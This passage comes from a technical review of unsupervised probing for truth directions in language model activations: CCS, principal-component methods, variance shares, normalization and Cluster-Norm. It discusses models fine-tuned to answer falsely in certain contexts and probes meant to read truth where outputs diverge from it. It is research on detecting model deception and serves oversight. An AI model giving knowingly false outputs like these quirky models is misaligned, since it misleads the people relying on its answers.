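of the questions. At 70 and 71 percent accuracy this is 58 percent. Averaged over ten runs of CCS, the observed agreement was higher than the formula predicts in every case.

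This result fits the view that CCS and PCA tend to find the same feature, but two unrelated methods can also agree more often than the independence formula predicts. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated methods each get 95 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones right. Both have an overall accuracy of 72.5 percent, for which the formula predicts 60 percent agreement. They would actually agree on about 70 percent, because both are more accurate on the same questions. The prompt experiments of Farquhar and colleagues are better evidence of a shared feature, because inserted words or opinions misled CCS and PCA in similar ways.

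Farquhar and colleagues used three of the ten datasets: film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and topic classification. They excluded the others for legal reasons or because Burns and colleagues had obtained poor accuracy on them. PCA's good scores with Farquhar and colleagues' default prompts therefore come partly from datasets on which such methods were already known to work, so they cannot show how often the first component succeeds in general.

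### Untrained directions

Even a random direction can classify better than chance. One reason is that the evaluation tries both ways of labeling the two sides as true and false, and counts the more accurate one. The other is that a random direction is rarely exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the true and false groups have slightly different means along it.

The size of this effect depends on truth's variance share. Assume that each answer is right for half of the questions, and that the remaining variance consists of normal noise spread over many directions. If truth contributes a share $s$ of the total variance, a random direction with the better naming has an average accuracy of

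$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}.$$

Random directions separate true from false with an average accuracy of 53 percent when truth accounts for 1 percent of the variance, 60 percent when it accounts for 10 percent, and 68 percent when it accounts for 30 percent. Individual directions vary around this average, and the best of many can do much better.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier finding that some random probes score highly through the naming step alone. They therefore drew ten million random directions as a baseline for probes on single texts and used labels to name the sides. They found that reasonably discriminative directions were "somewhat common". Farquhar and colleagues also use an untrained probe as the baseline for their comparisons.

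Burns and colleagues' table has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of TPC's margin comes from PCA finding a particularly good direction. This matters most for GPT-J, where TPC scores about 60 percent. For UnifiedQA, by contrast, under the assumptions above, a random direction would reach TPC's average of 78 percent only if truth accounted for more than half of the total variance.

Random directions also complicate the idea of a single truth direction. Farquhar and colleagues cite work that constructed several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy. In the worked example with noise variance 0.1, for instance, a direction 80 degrees away from the truth direction $t$, tilted only towards noise, still has its two groups 1.6 standard deviations on either side of zero and classifies 95 percent of questions correctly. High accuracy doesn't establish that a direction is close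 to the reference direction, so rank has to be measured with angles or variances as well.

### Scores that don't depend on a threshold

Mallen and colleagues evaluate TPC, which they call CRC, by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless direction and 1 for a perfect one. It does not require a cut-off, so splitting at zero does not lower TPC's score.

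Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. These answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors if it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a Bob prompt leads the model to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. In the main test, the researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice prompts and scored them against the truth on the hardest quarter of the Bob prompts. A probe should pass this test if it captures what is true, but not if it captures what the model is about to say.

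The reported score for each probe is the proportion of an AUROC gap that it recovers. The gap runs from 0.53, the average for a probe trained on Bob's erroneous labels, to 0.87, the figure for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. TPC recovered 54 percent of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.71. A supervised probe on the same contrast pairs recovered 75 percent, or 0.79.

The averages again conceal large differences between datasets. On three datasets (state and provincial capitals, book authors, and science questions) the quirky models barely behaved differently for the two characters, so the gap is too small for stable percentages. A fourth, on city populations, has only true statements among its easy examples. The other eight are more informative:

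| Dataset | Gap recovered by TPC | Gap recovered by the supervised pair probe |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | 81% |
| Subtraction | 63% | 49% |
| Squaring | 66% | 75% |
| Review sentiment | 82% | 92% |
| Multiplication | 73% | 88% |
| Modular addition | 42% | 73% |
| Implication or contradiction | 37% | 86% |
| City in the Northern Hemisphere | 38% | 92% |

The first component (TPC) beats the supervised probe on two datasets, comes within 15 percentage points of it on three, and falls at least 30 points short on the other three. On the hemisphere questions, a supervised probe on the same pairs recovers almost all of the gap, while TPC recovers little more than a third. Those activations evidently contained truth, but it did not dominate the first component.

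These results measure how well probes transfer from one kind of question to another, so they do not show where truth ranks among the components. TPC can beat a supervised probe here because the supervised probe may learn something specific to Alice's easy questions. TPC and CCS had low scores on the kind of question on which Mallen and colleagues fitted them, but those scores closely predicted how well each probe would do on Bob's questions. So when the first component does separate true from false, it usually keeps tracking truth even where the model's output does not. The fine-tuning may also have made the right answer more prominent than it would be in an ordinary model, because it trained each model on the same task that the probes tested.

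Fitting TPC on all examples, including Bob's, lowered its share of the gap from 54 to 36 percent. More data should make PCA's estimate more precise, so the drop probably comes from what the additional data contain. In Bob's contexts the model learned to favour answers that are often false, so the difference vectors also vary by whether an answer matches Bob's errors, and the first component can capture that variation instead of truth.

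The strongest evidence about rank comes from a smaller experiment with Mistral 7B, one of the eight models. Mallen and colleagues replaced their single prompt template with a random choice from at least ten, which differed in style and syntax. The share of the gap recovered by the supervised pair probe fell from 87 to 83 percent, while TPC's share fell from 59 to 6 percent. When they put the varied texts into a common frame that ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, TPC recovered 64 percent and the supervised probe 65. A linear probe trained on labels could therefore still recover truth under the mixed templates, but the first component captured almost none of it. The scores do not show whether truth had dropped to rank 2 or much further down.

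## How much of the variance the truth direction explains

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of how prominent truth is, but some researchers have directly measured the variance along truth directions. Their figures range from 0.49 percent to about 60 percent, mainly because they divide that variance by different totals.

### Published shares

Poulis and colleagues measured nine sets of statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model from Meta. Three sets contain arithmetic statements, which have one operation in A1 ("37 + 15 = 52."), two in A2 and three in A3. The other six sets are about cities. F0 statements give a city's country, F1 statements are negations such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", and F2 statements join two claims with "and". F3, F4 and F5 statements involve counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The lists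 have two cities in F3, five in F4 and six in F5. Half of the statements in each set are true.

For each set, Poulis and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations at the final token and used its weight vector as the truth direction. They calculated the fraction of the set's total activation variance that lay along this direction, and the fraction along the perpendicular direction with the most variance.

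The table lists these shares, followed by three from Bürger and colleagues, who mostly worked with averaged activations. The last two rows come from Poulis and colleagues, who repeated that analysis. In those rows, the general direction separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction reverses for negated ones.

| Model | Layer | Dataset | Vectors analysed | Denominator | Share of truth | Largest perpendicular share |
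|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25 | A1 | Single statements | Total variance of A1 | 1.01% | 32.56% |
| Same | 25 | A2 | Single statements | Total variance of A2 | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| Same | 25 | A3 | Single statements | Total variance of A3 | 0.49% | 28.17% |
| Same | 25 | F0 | Single statements | Total variance of F0 | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| Same | 25 | F1 | Single statements | Total variance of F1 | 13.62% | 8.51% |
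| Same | 25 | F2 | Single statements | Total variance of F2 | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| Same | 25 | F3 | Single statements | Total variance of F3 | 3.28% | 11.63% |
| Same | 25 | F4 | Single statements | Total variance of F4 | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| Same | 25 | F5 | Single statements | Total variance of F5 | 1.06% | 34.75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 | Six topics, affirmative | True and false averages per topic | Variance among 12 averages | About 60% (first component) | – |
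| Same | 12 | Six topics, affirmative and negated | True and false averages per topic | Variance among 24 averages | Over 60% (first two components) | – |
| Same | 12 | Same | Single statements | Total variance of raw activations | About 10% (same two directions) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 | Affirmative and negated | Averages, as above | Truth-related variance | General about 10%, polarity-sensitive about 38% | – |
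| Same | 12 | Affirmative and negated | Averages, as above | Truth-related variance | About 33% each | – |

### What else varies between single statements

In the arithmetic sets and the two harder counting sets, the truth direction explains roughly 1 percent of the variance or less, while one direction perpendicular to it explains 28 to 43 percent. Poulis and colleagues do not identify what that perpendicular direction represents, but it could plausibly be the size of the numbers or the country a statement names. On F1 and F2, the truth direction explains more variance than any direction perpendicular to it.

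These figures also limit how close truth can be to the first principal component. Let $s$ be truth's share, $r$ the largest perpendicular share, and $c$ the cosine between the truth direction and the first component. Then

$$c^2 \le \frac{s}{r} \quad \text{if } s < r, \qquad\qquad c^2 \ge \frac{s}{s+r} \quad \text{if } s > r.$$

The first bound holds because the variance along the truth direction is at least $c^2$ times that of the first component, whose share is at least $r$. The second holds because the first component's share cannot exceed $s + r$.

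On A1 to A3, F4 and F5, the cosine between truth and the first component is therefore at most 0.18, so the two are nearly perpendicular. On F1 and F2 it is at least 0.78, so the first component is the closest one to truth. The upper limits for F3 and F0 (0.53 and 0.76) are too loose to show which component is closest. Even for the simplest statements about cities, a 17 percent share of the variance does not guarantee that PCA would put truth first.

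Truth is even less prominent when the wording of statements varies. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) plotted activations from LLaMA-3.1-8B on their first two principal components. True and false statements about cities were almost linearly separable by layer 14, but true and false claims from two open-domain datasets overlapped at every layer. They attribute the overlap to vocabulary and syntax, which dominate the variance of longer sentences. Poulis and colleagues used datasets with fixed templates, so the shares of variance they report for simple facts are probably higher than they would be for more varied text.

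### How averaging turns 10 percent into 60

Bürger and colleagues subtracted each topic's mean separately for affirmative and negated statements, which removes differences between topics and between sentence forms. Averaging the true statements and the false statements of each topic separately then removes most of the differences between statements on the same topic, because the random variance of an average shrinks in proportion to the number of statements it covers. Each average covers between 82 statements, for the smallest topic (classes of animals, with 164 statements), and 748, for the largest (locations of cities, with 1,496).

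Suppose truth contributes 5 percent of the variance in single statements and random differences contribute the other 95 percent. Averaging over 100 statements reduces the random part from 95 to 0.95, so truth's share rises to $5/5.95$, or 84 percent, even though the model's representation of truth hasn't changed.

In published results, the first component explains a lower share of the variance, about 60 percent on affirmative statements. Noise left over from averaging probably explains only part of the remaining 40 percent. The rest would then be topic-specific differences between true and false statements. Bürger and colleagues found such differences. After they removed the two main truth dimensions from the activations, a linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from those statements no longer worked on other topics.

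A share of 60 percent is also less impressive with so few averages than it would be with hundreds of vectors. The first component of the affirmative averages must explain at least a sixth of the variance. When negated statements are included, the 24 averages form 12 opposite pairs, so the first two components together must also explain at least a sixth.

The share of variance also depends on the layer. In the repetition by Poulis and colleagues, the general direction's share of truth-related variance rose from about 10 percent at layer 7 to about 33 percent at layer 12, and by layer 16 it was larger than the polarity-sensitive direction's share. The difference between the table's shares at layers 12 and 25 may therefore reflect the layer as well as the different denominators.

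### Differences between true and false sentences

Subtracting within each pair removes the variation its two sentences share, without averaging. Vicidomini reports the AUROC with which the leading direction of his true-minus-false differences separates true from false sentences in unseen pairs, but not the share of the variance it explains. His fourteen models all have fewer than four billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

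He tested every model on CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims, many of them obscure. The leading direction's AUROC there ranged from 0.616 to 0.876, compared with 0.644 to 0.903 for a supervised probe. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini also compared different kinds of material:

| Material | Pairs | Leading direction | First two directions | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.989 |
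| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mixing it with CounterFact barely affects the supervised probe, but the leading direction loses much of its accuracy. The second direction recovers almost none of the loss, so most of the information the probe uses on the mixture must lie outside the first two directions.

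Vicidomini gives two reasons why the leading direction falls short: the model doesn't know some of the facts, and different kinds of fact have different truth directions. The evidence for the second is stronger. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32 percent of a sample of CounterFact prompts, yet the AUROC gap between the probe and the leading direction is only 0.011 wider on CounterFact than on common facts. That difference is smaller than the sampling error of a single AUROC with 250 pairs, which he estimates at about 0.022.

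He also states that the gap narrows within each model family as factual knowledge increases, but his table contains exceptions. The larger of two Granite models completed more prompts than the smaller (34 against 26 percent) but had a slightly wider gap (0.150 against 0.144). The chat version of Gemma-2-2b completed slightly fewer prompts than the base version but had a much narrower gap (0.007 against 0.098).

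In an earlier analysis that left out the final full stop, Vicidomini pooled eight kinds of fact in a Qwen model. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the truth direction for facts about continents, and it pointed partly opposite to the truth directions for facts about languages. He concludes that the kind of fact with the longest and most consistent differences determines the leading direction. A direction could therefore explain a large share of the variance without tracking truth in general.

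### The missing figure for yes/no difference vectors

None of these shares applies to the normalized difference vectors that TPC uses, and there appears to be no published figure for those. The accuracies Burns and colleagues report imply only a very low minimum for truth's share of the variance, because the detection threshold is about 0.09 percent for 600 pairs with even noise.

The shares for single statements suggest that the missing figure could be considerably higher than they are. In the earlier notation, an activation consists of a part $A(q)$ that both answers share and a part $B(q)$ that changes sign with the answer. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the total variances of these parts across questions. The normalized activations, taken singly, have total variance $V_A + V_B$, and subtraction removes the first term. If truth lies entirely in $B(q)$, its contribution relative to the total grows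 by a factor of

$$\frac{V_A + V_B}{V_B} = 1 + \frac{V_A}{V_B}.$$

For example, if the shared part has nine times the variance of the other, a contribution of 2 percent becomes 20 percent. Estimating this factor for a real model requires both variances from the same contrast pairs, so the figures from Poulis and colleagues cannot be converted.

The share may also change abruptly from one token to the next. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran TPC at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, at the answer word and at the full stop after it. On statements about cities, its accuracy was 99 percent at the answer and 51 percent at the full stop. CCS reached about 98 percent at the full stop, so the activations still encoded truth, but another feature dominated the first component. TPC's accuracy also fell on Amazon reviews, from 94 to 53 percent, but on film reviews it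 was 87 percent at both tokens.

### Small shares and high accuracy

Let $m$ be half the distance between the true and false groups along the truth direction, $\sigma$ the standard deviation within each group, and $T$ the total variance over all directions. For normally distributed groups of equal size, with a threshold halfway between them,

$$\text{share} = \frac{m^2 + \sigma^2}{T}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right).$$

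$T$ affects only the share, so wide variation in perpendicular directions doesn't make the truth direction a worse classifier. The share also combines the gap between the groups with the spread within them, although a larger gap raises accuracy and a larger spread lowers it.

The results of Poulis and colleagues illustrate both points. Probes for F3 reach an AUROC of about 1.0, although the truth direction accounts for only 3.28 percent of the variance at layer 25. The truth direction's share of the variance is similar in A1 (1.01 percent) and F4 (1.12 percent), but true and false statements separate visibly in A1 and are almost indistinguishable in F4, where the AUROC is 0.82. Under the assumptions above, that AUROC implies that truth explains only about 30 percent of the variance along the F4 direction, or about 0.3 percent of the total variance.

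A direction that explains a small share of the variance can also work on other datasets. The direction that Poulis and colleagues fitted to A1 also separated true from false in F0, F1 and F2, with a mean AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. In those three sets, the directions fitted to the statements themselves explain 14 to 29 percent of the variance.

How researchers fit the direction can also lower the share. A linear classifier gains accuracy by avoiding directions in which each group varies widely. If the two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the data never vary more along the best classifier's direction than along the line joining the group means, and they often vary much less. Shares based on trained probes may therefore understate how much truth contributes to the variance.

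Low variance is a greater obstacle when there are no labels. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS without its confidence term, leaving only the requirement that the two probabilities sum to one. A direction in which the activations hardly vary meets this requirement trivially, because both probabilities stay near 0.5. On five datasets where full CCS scored 87 to 100 percent, accuracy without the term fell to 60 to 70 percent. On film reviews, the learned directions had almost no overlap with the leading principal components of the activations.

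With the confidence term alone, accuracy was 81 to 100 percent, and on film reviews the average cosine with the first principal component exceeded 0.5. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose judging consistency relative to a direction's variance. Their criterion selects directions along which the sum of a pair's activations varies little compared with the activations themselves, so it can find truth even when truth doesn't have the largest variance.

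### Variance and the model's use of a direction

How much the model uses a direction depends on what later layers do with the activations, not only on the variance along that direction at one layer. Suppose a later neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation. Ignoring correlations with other directions, the variance it receives from a direction is the variance along that direction multiplied by the square of the neuron's weight on it. In A1, the largest perpendicular direction has about 32 times the variance of truth, so a neuron would receive equal variance from both if its weight on truth were about 5.7 times its weight on the other direction. A neuron with no weight on truth would not respond to it, however much of the variance truth explained.

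The direction a probe finds may also differ from the one the model uses. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates true from false activations from the direction an activation would have to move for the model to treat a false statement as true. The two are the same if the model represents other features at right angles to truth. Otherwise they can differ, and the share of variance one explains is then weak evidence of the share the other explains.

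Interventions provide more direct evidence. In six models, Vicidomini altered what the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, adds to the activations. Removing the component along the truth axis raised the AUROC at a later layer in 17 of 18 trials, by 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In three models, however, removing everything except that component at one layer lowered the later AUROC by 0.021 to 0.033. Later layers evidently turn some of what is perpendicular to the truth axis into a difference along it, so the variance along the axis at one layer doesn't include everything that contributes to that difference later. These experiments measure how well truth can be read from the activations, so they don't show whether the model's answers depend on it.

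## How normalization changes the rank

Researchers usually adjust activations before running PCA, and some adjustments change the variances that determine a component's rank. The table lists the common adjustments, from weakest to strongest, and their effects on the difference vectors.

| Adjustment | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, although PCA itself subtracts the mean difference vector | Variation in the answer's effect from question to question |
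| One mean per answer group | The average effect of the answer | The same variation |
| A mean per answer group for each prompt or dataset | Also the differences in that average effect between prompts or datasets | Variation between questions within one prompt or dataset |
| Division by the average length of each answer group's activations | The difference in overall scale between the groups | The order of the components, if the groups already had the same scale |
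| Division of each coordinate by its standard deviation | Differences in scale between coordinates | Correlations between coordinates |
| Whitening | Correlations and all differences in variance | No order of variance |

### Subtracting means

For TPC, subtracting one mean per answer group doesn't change the components, because PCA centres the differences anyway. Without any centring, the first component would usually reflect the answer word.

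Normalizing with a separate mean for each answer group is still a standard choice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses it for CCS and PCA probes on Llama 3.1 models.

Subtracting a single mean is not enough when the pairs come from several prompts. Suppose half of the pairs end in "Yes" or "No" and the other half in "True" or "False". The average effect of the answer then differs between the halves, and subtracting a single mean does not remove this difference. It behaves like the rival in the worked example, with $h_i = +1$ for one template and $-1$ for the other, and can push truth down to rank 2. Subtracting a separate mean for each template removes the rival completely, because $h_i$ is constant within a template.

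Burns and colleagues normalize the activations for each prompt separately, even when they pool a dataset's prompts to find one component. They also normalize each dataset separately when they test whether a direction found on one dataset works on another. Their accuracies therefore don't show whether truth would outrank the average differences between prompts.

Smaller groups carry a risk, because label imbalance within a group weakens truth just as imbalance in a whole dataset does. Suppose group $g$ holds a fraction $w_g$ of the pairs, and the first answer is right for a fraction $p_g$ of its questions. The variance that truth contributes falls from $a^2$ to

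$$a^2 \sum_g w_g\, 4p_g(1-p_g).$$

Burns and colleagues balance the labels of each dataset, so $p_g$ is close to one half under every prompt. This is not guaranteed when an algorithm chooses the groups.

### Changing the scale

Burns and colleagues also divide each answer group's activations by a single number proportional to their average length, a step they describe as less essential than subtracting the mean. If both groups have the same average length, every variance shrinks by the same factor, and neither ranks nor variance shares change. If the groups are divided by different numbers $r_+$ and $r_-$, the difference vector becomes

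$$\Big(\frac{1}{r_+}+\frac{1}{r_-}\Big)\big(B(q)-\bar B\big) + \Big(\frac{1}{r_+}-\frac{1}{r_-}\Big)\big(A(q)-\bar A\big),$$

so the part that the two texts share no longer cancels completely. The leak is usually small. When the lengths differ by 10 percent, the variance of $A(q)$ enters with about 0.2 percent of the weight given to $B(q)$. It would matter only if the questions varied hundreds of times more along some shared direction than the answer's effect does along the truth direction.

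Farquhar and colleagues divide by the standard deviation instead. If this is done separately for each coordinate, it can reorder the components. In the worked example with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the rival has rank 1. Suppose that $A(q)$ is constant, the rival lies in a single coordinate, and truth is spread evenly over the other 999. After the division, all coordinates have equal variance. The rival has the variance of one coordinate, while truth's variance adds up over 999 coordinates to about 83 times as much, so truth moves to rank 1.

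Normalization can also lower truth's rank. With $b = 2$, truth starts at rank 1, but if it lies in one coordinate and the rival extends over the rest, the division leaves the rival with about 39 times the variance of truth. In both cases, the truth direction classifies equally well before and after the division. In real activations, the standard deviations also include the variation in $A(q)$, so a coordinate may shrink because the questions differ there, even if the answer has little effect on it.

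Whitening goes further and equalizes the variance in every direction. It multiplies each difference vector by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix:

$$\tilde c_i = \Sigma^{-1/2} c_i, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tilde c_i \tilde c_i^{\top} = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I.$$

After whitening, every direction of length one has a variance of 1, which is $1/D$ of the total in $D$ dimensions. Any set of perpendicular directions then satisfies the definition of principal components, and the order software lists them in is arbitrary. Truth therefore has no rank, although the vectors still contain it. Since $w^{\top}c_i = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)^{\top}\tilde c_i$, every projection of the original vectors is also a projection of the whitened ones, up to a change of length. A direction that separated true from false before whitening has a counterpart that separates them equally well afterwards,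 but variance no longer helps to find it.

With 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and whitening is possible only within the 599 dimensions that the centred vectors span. All 600 whitened vectors are then equally far from one another, so no grouping of the pairs stands out, whatever the original activations looked like.

### The rescaling objection

Burns and colleagues themselves point out a drawback of TPC, which is that the variance along a direction is not intrinsic to a network's behaviour. Suppose an invertible matrix $S$ stretches the activation $h$ along the truth direction, and the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Replacing $W$ with $WS^{-1}$ compensates exactly:

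$$(WS^{-1})(Sh) = Wh.$$

The layer computes the same result as before, but the variance along the truth direction has changed. In the worked example with $b = 4$, stretching the truth direction by a factor of 1.4 raises its variance from 9.1 to 17.8, above the rival direction's 16.1. Truth moves from rank 2 to rank 1, and TPC's accuracy rises from 50% to almost 100%.

Compensation isn't always exact in practice, because most language models divide an activation by a measure of its overall size before passing it to a layer. Stretching one direction changes that size by a different amount for each text. Still, many sets of weights can produce nearly the same behaviour with different variances, and the starting weights and training procedure partly determine which set training reaches.

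Calling truth "salient" because it has high variance therefore describes one network's activations at one layer, in that network's coordinates and after a particular normalization. Truth's share of the variance predicts whether TPC will work there, but a high share isn't evidence that the network relies heavily on truth, since stretching can give truth any share without changing what the network does. Likewise, if truth has 2 percent of the variance in one model and 20 percent in another, the models may still use it to the same extent.

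The objection doesn't apply to BSS, which Burns and colleagues designed to avoid it. BSS divides the variance within the two groups by the variance along the same direction, so stretching that direction doesn't change the result. BSS matches TPC's average accuracy, which supports the weaker claim that true and false answers often form separate groups, whatever the scale.

### Normalizing within clusters

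Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use normalization to remove competing features that nobody has identified in advance. They average the two activations of each pair to get $A(q)$, then cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being given the number of clusters. Within each cluster, they subtract the mean of each answer group and divide by its standard deviation. They then run TPC or CCS on all the pairs together.

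Ignoring the division, the difference vector for a question in cluster $g$ is

$$c(q) = 2\big(B(q) - \bar B_g\big).$$

If the questions in a cluster share a rival property, such as a word inserted into their prompts, its effect on the answer is the same throughout the cluster, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. The researcher doesn't need to know what the property is, but it must be prominent enough in $A(q)$ to form clusters.

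Laurito and colleagues mainly tested Mistral-7B at layer 24. They trained on 70 percent of each dataset and applied ordinary normalization to the rest, because new data may not belong to any of the training clusters. This leaves the rival feature in the test set, so a probe can't rely on it and still classify that set accurately.

| Test | TPC, ordinary | TPC, clustered | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered | Supervised probe |
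|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Film reviews with a character's opinion | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Factual claims, default prompt | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Factual claims, instructions to read literally | 79% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 81% |
| Factual claims, same instructions attributed to a professor | 79% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 81% |

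The random-word test gives direct evidence about rank, because the first component sorted the reviews by the inserted word with ordinary normalization and by sentiment with clustering. In the tests on factual claims, by contrast, no inserted feature competed with truth. Accuracy there depended on the prompt, and clustering made almost no difference to it.

The results for the character's opinion are harder to interpret, since clustering improved CCS by 21 points but TPC by only one. One possible reason is that clustering is designed to leave combinations of truth with other features in place. If part of the model's representation of truth reverses direction depending on whether the character approves of the film, that part can still dominate the first component. The accuracies alone can't confirm this. In a further test where the character's opinion was only implied, ordinary TPC already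 scored 96 to 100 percent, so there was no failure for clustering to correct.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the first two tests on five other models. Clustering usually raised accuracy, more with random words than with opinions. But it lowered accuracy on the opinion test with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which answer is right. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and say it seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. It is doubtful for film reviews, because their sentiment can appear in $A(q)$. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, "positive" would be the right answer for every question in one cluster and for none in the other. Each cluster's mean would then contain the whole truth feature, and subtracting the mean would erase it.

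The earlier formula shows how quickly this happens. Suppose truth contributes a variance of 9 before clustering, and there are two equal clusters.

| Largest share of one right answer in each cluster | Variance that truth still contributes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.00 |
| 70% | 7.56 |
| 90% | 3.24 |
| 99% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 |

Laurito and colleagues did not test such a case. In their random-word experiment, accuracy on sentiment was 81 percent, so the clusters did not coincide with sentiment. The inserted word probably protects truth here, because it gives the algorithm something more prominent to cluster by. The risk is greatest when truth is the most prominent property of the questions, and a researcher without labels couldn't easily tell that clustering had removed it.

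### Adding other criteria to variance

EleutherAI, an AI research group, extended TPC into VINC (variance, invariance, negative covariance), which uses variance as one of several criteria. The group later developed VINC-S, which adds supervision. Each statement and its negation appear in several paraphrases, because a consistent judgement of truth should not depend on the wording.

Let $\bar X^+$ contain the average activation of each statement's paraphrases, and $\bar X^-$ the same for the negations. $X_i^+$ and $X_i^-$ contain the separate paraphrases for question $i$. The four criteria are

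$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{var}} &= \operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^+) + \operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^-),\\
A_{\text{inv}} &= -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\operatorname{Cov}(X_i^+) + \operatorname{Cov}(X_i^-)\big],\\
A_{\text{neg}} &= -\operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^+, \bar X^-) - \operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^-, \bar X^+),\\
A_{\text{sup}} &= \operatorname{Cov}\big([\bar x_T,\ \bar x_F]\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The variance and negation terms, $A_{\text{var}}$ and $A_{\text{neg}}$, are the confidence and consistency terms of the earlier decomposition in matrix form. $A_{\text{inv}}$ penalises directions along which paraphrases differ. $A_{\text{sup}}$ uses labels and favours the difference between the mean true activation $\bar x_T$ and the mean false activation $\bar x_F$. VINC-S takes the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue of

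$$A = \alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}, \qquad \alpha,\beta,\gamma,\sigma \ge 0.$$

VINC omits the supervision term. The method reduces to TPC when each question has one wording and only the variance and negation terms are used, with equal weights. With only the supervision term, it gives the mass-mean direction. Stretching a direction makes all four terms grow, so the rescaling objection still applies.

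EleutherAI also replaces mean subtraction with LEACE, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property. Here the properties are which answer a text ends in and which paraphrase it contains. LEACE removes more than subtracting group means does, because it removes all variation along the relevant directions and not only the average difference. If truth overlaps with those directions, LEACE removes part of it too.

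EleutherAI trained probes on the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, using easy questions in Alice's truthful contexts, and tested them on harder questions in Bob's contexts. With paraphrases in a common frame and results averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the mass-mean direction and 0.611 for TPC. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small and the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". The activations were also unusual for these models, because EleutherAI recorded them at the answer token, while fine-tuning had prepared the models for the end of the prompt.

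EleutherAI found that variance was an important criterion for finding truth in the trained models it tested, even if variance is arbitrary in principle, as the rescaling objection holds. EleutherAI had suspected that variance would be useless because it has no principled connection to truth. The best settings all included the variance term and excluded the negation term, because the negation term lowered performance across layers.

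*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package that implements CCS, VINC and supervised probes. The package uses VINC by default, so results from the standard settings are not directly comparable with published figures for CCS or TPC.

### Ordering by relative contrast

Schouten and Bloem turn their relative criterion into an eigenproblem, which compares the variance of the differences with that of the activations themselves. Let $X_+$ and $X_-$ contain the mean-centred activations for the two answers, one pair per row, and let $X$ contain the rows of both. They define

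$$C = X_+ + X_-, \qquad D = X_+ - X_-.$$

$C$ captures what the members of a pair have in common, and $D$ what separates them. Their difference-relative version (DRC) solves

$$\big(D^{\top}D - X^{\top}X\big)\,w = \mu\, w, \qquad D^{\top}D - X^{\top}X = -\big(X_+^{\top}X_- + X_-^{\top}X_+\big).$$

A large positive eigenvalue $\mu$ means that the two texts of a pair tend to lie far from zero on opposite sides. A negative one means that they tend to lie on the same side. Starting from $C$ instead of $D$ reverses the signs of the eigenvalues and gives the same directions in the opposite order. The ratio-relative version (RRC) solves

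$$D^{\top}D\,w = \omega\, X^{\top}X\,w.$$

Here the eigenvalue $\omega$ is the variation in the differences divided by the variation in the activations. It ranges from 0, when the two texts always have the same projection, to 2, when their projections are always exact opposites.

The earlier split into shared and answer-dependent parts shows how these orderings differ from TPC's. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the variances of $A(q)$ and $B(q)$ along a unit direction. The table gives each method's score per pair for three invented directions. The truth direction has $v_A = 0.1$ and $v_B = 2$. The other two both have $v_B = 4$, but one has a large shared part ($v_A = 6$) and the other a small one ($v_A = 0.1$).

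| Ordering | Score | Truth | Rival with large shared part | Rival with small shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | $4v_B$ | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Variance term of VINC | $2(v_A + v_B)$ | 4.2 | 20 | 8.2 |
| DRC | $2(v_B - v_A)$ | 3.8 | −4 | 7.8 |
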